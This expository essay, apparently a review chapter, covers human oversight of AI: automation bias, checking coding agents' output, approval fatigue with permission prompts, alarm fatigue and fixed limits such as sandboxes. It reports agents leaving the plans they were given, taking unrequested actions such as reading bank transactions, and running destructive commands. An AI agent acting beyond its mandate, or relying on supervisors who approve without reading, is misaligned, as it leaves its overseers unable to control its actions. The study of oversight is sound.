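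Comparing accuracy avoids both problems. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. When the chatbot had a wrong answer, people with access to it solved 31.5%, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. The experiment randomly assigned both access to the chatbot and its wrong answers, so the 14.3-point difference measures the effect of access to wrong advice on accuracy. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it had wrong. If having it available did not affect accuracy on the others, the loss on the puzzles where they consulted it was about 27 points. This is a serious loss, but only about a third of what one might infer from the 80% figure.

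The chatbot also helped. When it was right, people solved 71.0% of the puzzles. It gave roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so they averaged about 51% overall, a little better than people working alone. If their behaviour stayed the same, the chatbot would need to be right only about 36% of the time for them to match that group. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, averaging 77%, compared with 65% for people without the chatbot. Confidence did not fall reliably among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

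*AI Knows Best?* (2025) made a similar comparison with decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without an explanation, lay people were wrong on 76% of the questions and tutors on 66%. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. The comparison is needed because people would have given some of the wrong answers unaided.

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded participants' answers and not their reasoning, so some participants may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

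The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot about as often as people without a limit and followed its wrong answers at a similar rate (72% and 75%). The deadline lowered accuracy with or without the chatbot. On puzzles without it, the share of correct answers fell from 47% to 33%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the share fell from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong.

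The third experiment tested pay and feedback together. Some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The table shows the share of puzzles each group solved.

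| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| With pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Pay and feedback improved every result, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice. When the chatbot was wrong, people did 12 points worse than unaided without pay and feedback, and 19 points worse with them. The unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, so the increase from 12 to 19 may be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. An employer can copy the pay more easily than the feedback, because someone who approves an analysis or a piece of code may not learn for months whether it was sound.

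### Finished work that passes its tests

An agent's finished work may include hundreds of lines of code, so the supervisor has to decide what to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers make that decision. Each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

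The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They had rarely skipped checking altogether, as the number of tasks that reached each stage shows.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two further tasks, programmers fixed the defect by another route. The largest drop came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five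 tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether their code was correct. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. A manager may therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than by asking "Are you sure?".

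Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went into making the repair, so the difference doesn't show how much longer people need to look. Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

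A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after one that had failed its tests, programmers fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). This fits with complacency returning after a single success, but the second figure comes from only six people. Even if 11 different people had done those tasks, one fix in 11 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 40%. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

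The programmers improved after they saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but were better at recognising a defect. Practice may explain part of the gain. Some said the results had made them suspect a trap, and ordinary work may not arouse that suspicion. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more.

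Other programmers were similarly overconfident when they judged single lines of code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If every judgement was a choice between correct and incorrect, they had a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, compared with 2.3 for the reviewer in the earlier worked example. With a d′ this low, telling programmers to be more suspicious would make them reject many more correct assertions for each extra incorrect one they caught.

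### Overruling a machine that is right

People also ignore machines that judge better than they do, as most of the bail judges in the first section did. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Overruling may not fully explain why access to the model helped so little, since the researchers suggested that the doctors lacked skill in questioning it.

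*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experts tend to discount even superior advice, and that professional forecasters became less accurate by doing so. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. In other experiments, lay people gave the same advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, so people have no general tendency to trust machines too much or too little.

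Deferring to the machine can be the rational choice. Suppose that a machine answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a supervisor 75%, and that their errors are unrelated. The machine alone will be right on 22.5% of the questions and the supervisor alone on 7.5%, so when they disagree, the machine will be right three times out of four. A supervisor who always deferred would raise their accuracy from 75% to 90%.

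The supervisor can do better than 90% only by recognising some of the machine's errors. This requires information the machine lacks, such as a symptom that nobody entered in the patient's file. In this example, overruling the machine makes sense only if the new information is more than three times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. Weaker evidence may be enough if a wrong "no" does far more damage than a wrong "yes".

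The argument depends on the supervisor knowing how accurate the machine is on cases of the same kind. A machine that is accurate on average may still do badly on one type of case. A supervisor who always defers also catches none of the machine's errors, so their employer pays for supervision it does not get. Encouraging people to intervene more often may not help, because they may do so in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

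### Teaching people about the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check, but this seems to do little. In a second flight-simulation experiment, Skitka's group trained 144 students in three ways. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another learned that they must, and a third learned about the errors people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who learned they could verify and 3.31 for those who learned they must. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid gave no prompt.

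Explaining the bias takes only minutes and is unlikely to annoy anyone, so it is worth including in any training. But it does not solve the problem. Even the best-trained students followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and Qazi's doctors had 20 hours of training.

### Recording one's own answer first

Anchoring depends on seeing the machine's answer early, so an obvious response is to make people commit to their own answer first. A disagreement then shows them where to look more closely. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt people before they accept an answer automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, for one-off decisions, such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations. But it also cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods all failed, particularly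 among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the order with 70 doctors and an AI system designed for joint diagnosis. One group gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's first. In both groups, the system then compared the two assessments and commented on where they differed. Doctors who answered first had a final score of 82%, and doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that chance could explain. Without AI, the score was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher.

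This result makes sense because the AI alone scored 87%, and anchoring on a good answer usually improves one's own. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial shows that answering first may lower doctors' accuracy when advice is mostly sound, but it provides little evidence of how well answering first protects them from bad advice. The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, but only 3% when it had not. Agreement between the two means much less when the AI has already seen the doctor's answer. A designer can prevent this by having the AI finish its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

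Doctors who answered first took modestly longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors in the answer-first group who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. Some of the six had pasted in the case without an answer of their own, which suggests that busy people will skip the step if the software lets them. Nearly all the doctors in both groups enjoyed working with the system and said they would use it in their daily work, though they might feel differently after months of extra typing.

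Recording a first answer also lets an organisation see what the advice changed. In Everett's trial, comparing doctors' answers before and after they saw the AI's assessment showed that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

For longer work, working out a full answer oneself would cancel most of the benefit of using an agent. A programmer could instead write down beforehand one or two results that the finished code must produce, such as a zero balance after a charge and an equal refund. This would address the weakness that Dissanayake and colleagues found, but they did not test it. The choice of question also made a small difference in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which people checked an AI's writing plans and drafts with the help of different prompts. Those who had to examine the plan's assumptions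 overlooked errors least often, and those who had to consider "what if" questions did so most often. No other pair of methods differed reliably.

### Explanations

An explanation can help a supervisor find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph on why code is correct often does not, because the reader still has to work through the code. Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from explanations of assertions.

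The format of an AI's explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, brought no clear benefit. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses given with little or no explanation. This is surprising because such lists are standard medical practice and are meant to keep a doctor's mind open.

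Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, no less often than those who saw almost no explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained in one analysis that allowed for this, but disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better answers and not from better checking. The reasoning was also about three times as long as the plain output, which means much more reading for someone who handles dozens of cases a day.

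### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help a supervisor decide which answers to check, because it applies equally to all of them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

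Doctors who received the warnings scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so Qazi and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed.

The warnings may have looked better than they would in practice because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, and the other three models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others with similar training may make it too and rate the answer highly. The doctor would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than seeing no light.

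The doctor can read a number and a colour in seconds, but someone has to pay for three more models to assess every case. False warnings are a bigger problem. Each one makes the doctor recheck a sound answer and may lead them to reject it, as Lyell's medical students did when faulty software flagged a safe medicine. If most red lights are wrong, doctors will have good reason to stop looking at them.

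## Approving a stream of requests

Approving actions one at a time seems to have advantages over watching or checking. The agent waits for an answer, so the supervisor can't miss a request by looking away, and a harmful command doesn't run until someone approves it. But a coding agent may ask permission to run a command or change a file dozens or hundreds of times a day, and nearly all of these requests are harmless. Supervisors tend to scrutinize requests less as they accumulate, which software engineers call approval fatigue.

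The name covers three changes: people may stop reading the requests, grow tired of deciding, or learn, correctly, that most requests are safe. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and found all three. One clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Another read each request and found this exhausting. Two others granted permission more readily as they got to know particular agents. In a follow-up survey, 48% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

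### Habit, tiredness and learning

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. A permission prompt has the same layout and button each time, so people can learn the response without taking in the command. One of ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". This can happen even to someone who is rested and has made few decisions that day. Habituation to prompts also predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people accepted consent boxes out of habit because the boxes looked like familiar boilerplate.

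Each request also interrupts whatever else the supervisor is doing. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, about eight seconds each. At that rate, 100 requests take 13 minutes, plus the time needed to get back into the other work. A supervisor in a hurry can save time by approving requests without reading them.

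Approving requests without reading them can be rational. Suppose that one request in 10,000 does damage that would take the programmer ten hours to repair. Even if reading always revealed the danger, it would save an average of 3.6 seconds per request, less than the eight seconds that reading takes. If the damage instead took up 100 hours of other people's time, reading would save an average of 36 seconds per request, which would be well worth it to the company, though perhaps still not to the programmer. But it is hard to know how rare harmful requests are. After 100 harmless requests, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%.

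Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish habit from justified trust. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, approvals rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over a similar period, reviewers in the same projects became less likely to approve changes written by people. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better, and the study did not measure code quality. Approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than calendar time, which counts against a general improvement in the agents, but reviewers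 may still have learned which tasks to give them.

In Salerno's survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, whereas people who were simply tired of deciding should be careless about every request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. That may be sensible for some types, such as listing the files in a folder. Developers who knew of security incidents skipped close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents.

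### Anthropic's test with a dangerous command

These surveys rely on self-reports, but Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has tested behaviour directly. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it.

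Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The 17% is more troubling than the fall to 5%, because five out of six testers approved the command even when it came early. If everyone had done as well as the early group, the overall share who did not approve it would have been 17% instead of 13.6%, so whatever built up during the session explains few of the approvals. Testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work with agents, or they may never have thought the command mattered.

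After 50 prompts, the testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than the 3% of all commands that ordinary users refuse. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, d′ was about 0.8 overall and 0.2 late in a session, where 0 would mean they could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they also became less likely to refuse safe commands, part of the decline in refusing dangerous ones would reflect a stricter criterion for refusal rather than lower sensitivity.

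The study's design could have lowered the refusal rate, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Among Salerno's practitioners, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention there. A tester who approved a destructive command in a throwaway workspace may have read the command but not cared about the workspace. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

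The decline over time is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Each tester received one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who reaches 50 prompts may work faster, let the agent do more or approve more readily from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random, and even if it was, only people with long sessions could receive it late. Following the same people through several dangerous commands would help, though after the first one they might guess the purpose of the test.

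Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It published the study when it announced that an automatic check, which had blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers. A low score for humans supported that decision. The outside vendor recorded the answers, which guards against miscounting but not against a task or setting that happens to disadvantage people. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent confirmation of a separate claim about the product's resistance to attack.

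According to Anthropic, people in normal use approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This shows that the same users can still object, though the 13-fold difference in rejection rates doesn't show that they examine plans 13 times as carefully. A plan contains many choices that a programmer may reasonably want to change, and rejecting it may only mean "do this part differently", while most single commands contain nothing objectionable.

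### Automatic approval and interruption

Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

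Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means automatic approval alone is poor evidence of neglect. But Anthropic also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the default settings push everyone towards manual approval at first.

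Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had enough help or wanted to take over the next step. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in roughly 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many harmful actions they miss.

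The new method has its own limits. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which anyone can watch, but the longest 0.1% last more than 45 minutes, well after Mackworth's radar observers began to miss signals. A supervisor can interrupt an agent while it is rewriting the wrong module, but a deletion takes a fraction of a second and is over before anyone can stop it.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

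Hospitals had a similar problem decades before coding agents existed. Monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm or breathing looks abnormal, and prescribing software warns of dangerous doses and combinations. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

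Studies of drug warnings usually measure how often doctors override them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies with override rates from 49% to 96%. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors prescribing for outpatients overrode about half of the alerts. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate. An override rate therefore has the same defect as an approval rate, because it counts sensible dismissals and missed dangers together.

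In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more reminders in the same visit and when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance did not depend on how much work they had. Simple habituation would predict that acceptance of new reminders would decline over the following months, but it did not. These results suggest clutter and uninformative repetition as the cause more than tiredness, although the records can't show what the clinicians were thinking.

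False alarms do harm partly by making people less likely to act on later alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish two kinds of dependence on a warning system. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, and missed dangers reduce reliance. In their experiments, student pilots did a tracking task while an imperfect system warned of conflicts with approaching aircraft. When the system gave four false alarms for every conflict it missed, the pilots complied less than when the two errors were equally common, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately.

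In this experiment, fewer misses justified the extra false alarms, but about half of the aircraft really were on a conflicting course. Even the version with many false alarms was right 42 times out of 58 (72%), compared with 11% for the heart alarms. Coding agents' requests are even less like the pilots' alerts, because dangerous requests are so rare that nearly every prompt is in effect a false alarm. These false alarms add to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets.

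### Whether deciding wears people out

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions uses up mental energy, and its best-known evidence comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger's group suggested that judges who had made many decisions in a row fell back on the easier choice, which was to refuse.

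Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually did worse, tended to appear last before a break. Danziger's group answered that the pattern remained when they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, then showed by simulation that scheduling could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would hear mainly short, unfavourable ones at the end. Fatigue may still have some effect, but the size of the published effect is not credible evidence of how repeated decisions affect a supervisor.

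The theory behind it, ego depletion, has also done poorly in large replications. The theory is that self-control draws on a limited store, which one demanding task can run down before the next. Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 people and found an effect close to zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran another with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people, and their main test did not find a reliable effect either.

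Field studies in healthcare disagree about decision fatigue. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan et al., 2019) found that nurses on a Scottish telephone helpline made more cautious decisions the longer they had worked since their last break. But *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson et al., 2025) tested precise predictions on a large body of medical judgements and found support for none of them. Andersson and colleagues argue that much of the earlier evidence has other explanations, and that vague predictions make the theory hard to refute. Fatigue is said to make parole judges refuse more often, nurses refer more callers onwards and programmers approve more requests, so almost any change can be called the "easier" choice afterwards.

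None of this casts doubt on the effects of lost sleep or a long watch, which have much better support. Approving requests also takes effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the possible consequences of the next one. But an employer who treats approval fatigue as depleted willpower will offer more breaks, and even a rested person can approve requests without reading them.

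### Fewer and weightier requests

The obvious remedy is to cut the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and shows that referring more actions to that person can make a system less safe. The model assumes fatigue rather than demonstrating it, but the Anthropic figures give a sense of the possible gain. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful, and a person who must approve them all refuses 5% of the harmful ones. That person stops one harmful action every four days. If a filter refers only 20 actions, including four of the harmful ones, and the person refuses 17% of those four, they stop about two every three days. This is nearly three times as many, but more than four harmful actions a day still go ahead.

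Yan's experiment also suggests that people don't necessarily think more about each request when they receive fewer. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participants. A third group set rules in advance.

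| | Approve every action | Model refers some | Own standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests answered | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who received only ten requests blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions, even though these made up 70% of the requests they saw, compared with 39% for people who received more. The session took about 11 minutes, so habits had little time to form. The result is therefore better evidence of how people judge requests than of how they behave over a long working day.

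A more consequential request must also give the supervisor the information that matters to the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and finds uninformative prompts in 31 of them. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an ordinary command to clear out old build files, which is safe in one workspace and destructive in another. The supervisor cannot see that difference in the command itself, but could see it in a prompt such as "this will delete 4,000 files, 12 of which have no backup".

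Designers can also make dangerous requests look and feel different, for example by having the user type the name of the database that the agent is about to delete. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such deliberate friction at strategic points and rotating the people who approve requests. The friction has to stay rare, because if every command required typing, people would soon type without thinking too, or switch the prompts off.

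### Approving a plan or a batch

A supervisor can approve the plan before work begins instead of approving each step. This replaces dozens of interruptions with one. It also shows the supervisor how each action relates to the goal, which makes it easier to notice an action that doesn't belong.

But reviewing plans can become routine too. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply let them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One read a page at most and later lost 30 minutes to a problem described in a section they had skipped. Felder and colleagues then built a system that divides a plan into editable parts and displays the agent's assumptions. Sixteen developers used both this system and the ordinary planning tools. With the new system, a larger share of their changes concerned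 what the software should do and how to verify it, and they felt more in control but took longer. These results do not measure how many faults the developers caught.

Approving a plan also doesn't bind the agent to it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which agents often departed from the plans they were given. Plan approval therefore needs a second check that stops the agent when it attempts something outside the plan.

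Batching lets a supervisor approve or reject several actions with one decision. If one action in 500 is harmful, about one in 25 batches of 20 actions contains a harmful one, so each decision is more likely to matter. But a supervisor who reads only the first few lines of the list will often miss the harmful action. Batches suit similar, reversible actions, such as renaming files, where an odd one stands out. A payment batched with 19 file renames would get too little attention. Batching also doesn't work if each action depends on the one before, because the agent must wait for the batch to fill.

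### Fixed limits

Some permissions are better decided before the agent starts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a tiered system in which the agent may read and search files without asking. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can undo those edits through version control. Shell commands and anything outside the project undergo a further check. Such limits remove the requests that get people into the habit of saying yes, and a firm ban works as well on the five-hundredth request as on the first.

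Users who set their own limits often set them too loosely. In Anthropic's August figures, half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Forty-three per cent had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. The rule probably seemed narrow to the person who wrote it. Automatic approval also appeared in 80 of the 290 incident reports. The reports don't show how much it raised the risk, because we don't know how common it was in trouble-free sessions.

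In Yan's experiment, the opposite happened. People set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action and 46% among those whose requests the model had filtered. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. Yan added some people to this group later, so recruitment was not fully random and part of the difference may come from who they were. The "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 unrequested actions. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

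An organisation can write the firm rules itself rather than leave them to each user. Some rules already have majority support among the practitioners in Salerno's survey, where 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrative rights. Deletion is harder to ban, since many tasks require it and only 23% would rule it out entirely. Limiting the consequences of deletion may work better than limiting the commands, for example by letting the agent delete only files that it created or that have a backup. A common alternative is to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area in which it may act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cautions that a sandbox protects only while its boundary is configured correctly, and that an agent working freely inside it produces no prompts that might reveal a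 mistake.

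## Taking over when the machine fails

An agent that works inside fixed limits may run for an hour without asking its supervisor anything, then stop with half the files changed and an error it can't fix. Someone then has to work out what happened and finish the job by hand, perhaps after months of leaving such work to the agent.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are badly placed to take over when machines fail in industrial plants. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operators with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Mostly, they have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

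Watching gives operators no practice in controlling the plant. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. Fine timing fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults, because people recall best what they use often.

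The operator also lacks current knowledge of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this. Because the machine handles the routine cases, the operator takes over only when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than usual from someone who has less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training.

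This short paper is an argument with few data, and it doesn't show how fast operators lose situation awareness or skill. Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Operators can lose it within a session and regain it after some reading, but skill takes longer to lose and needs practice to restore.

### Losing track within a session

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps with decisions or makes them, and the system then failed. People with low situation awareness made decisions more slowly after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was switching from processing information actively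 to receiving it passively. If so, a supervisor could watch the screen throughout and still not be ready to take over.

One remedy is to automate only part of the work so that operators stay involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this approach. A coding agent could, for instance, propose three ways to fix a fault and let the programmer choose, though choosing would take up some of the time that the agent saves.

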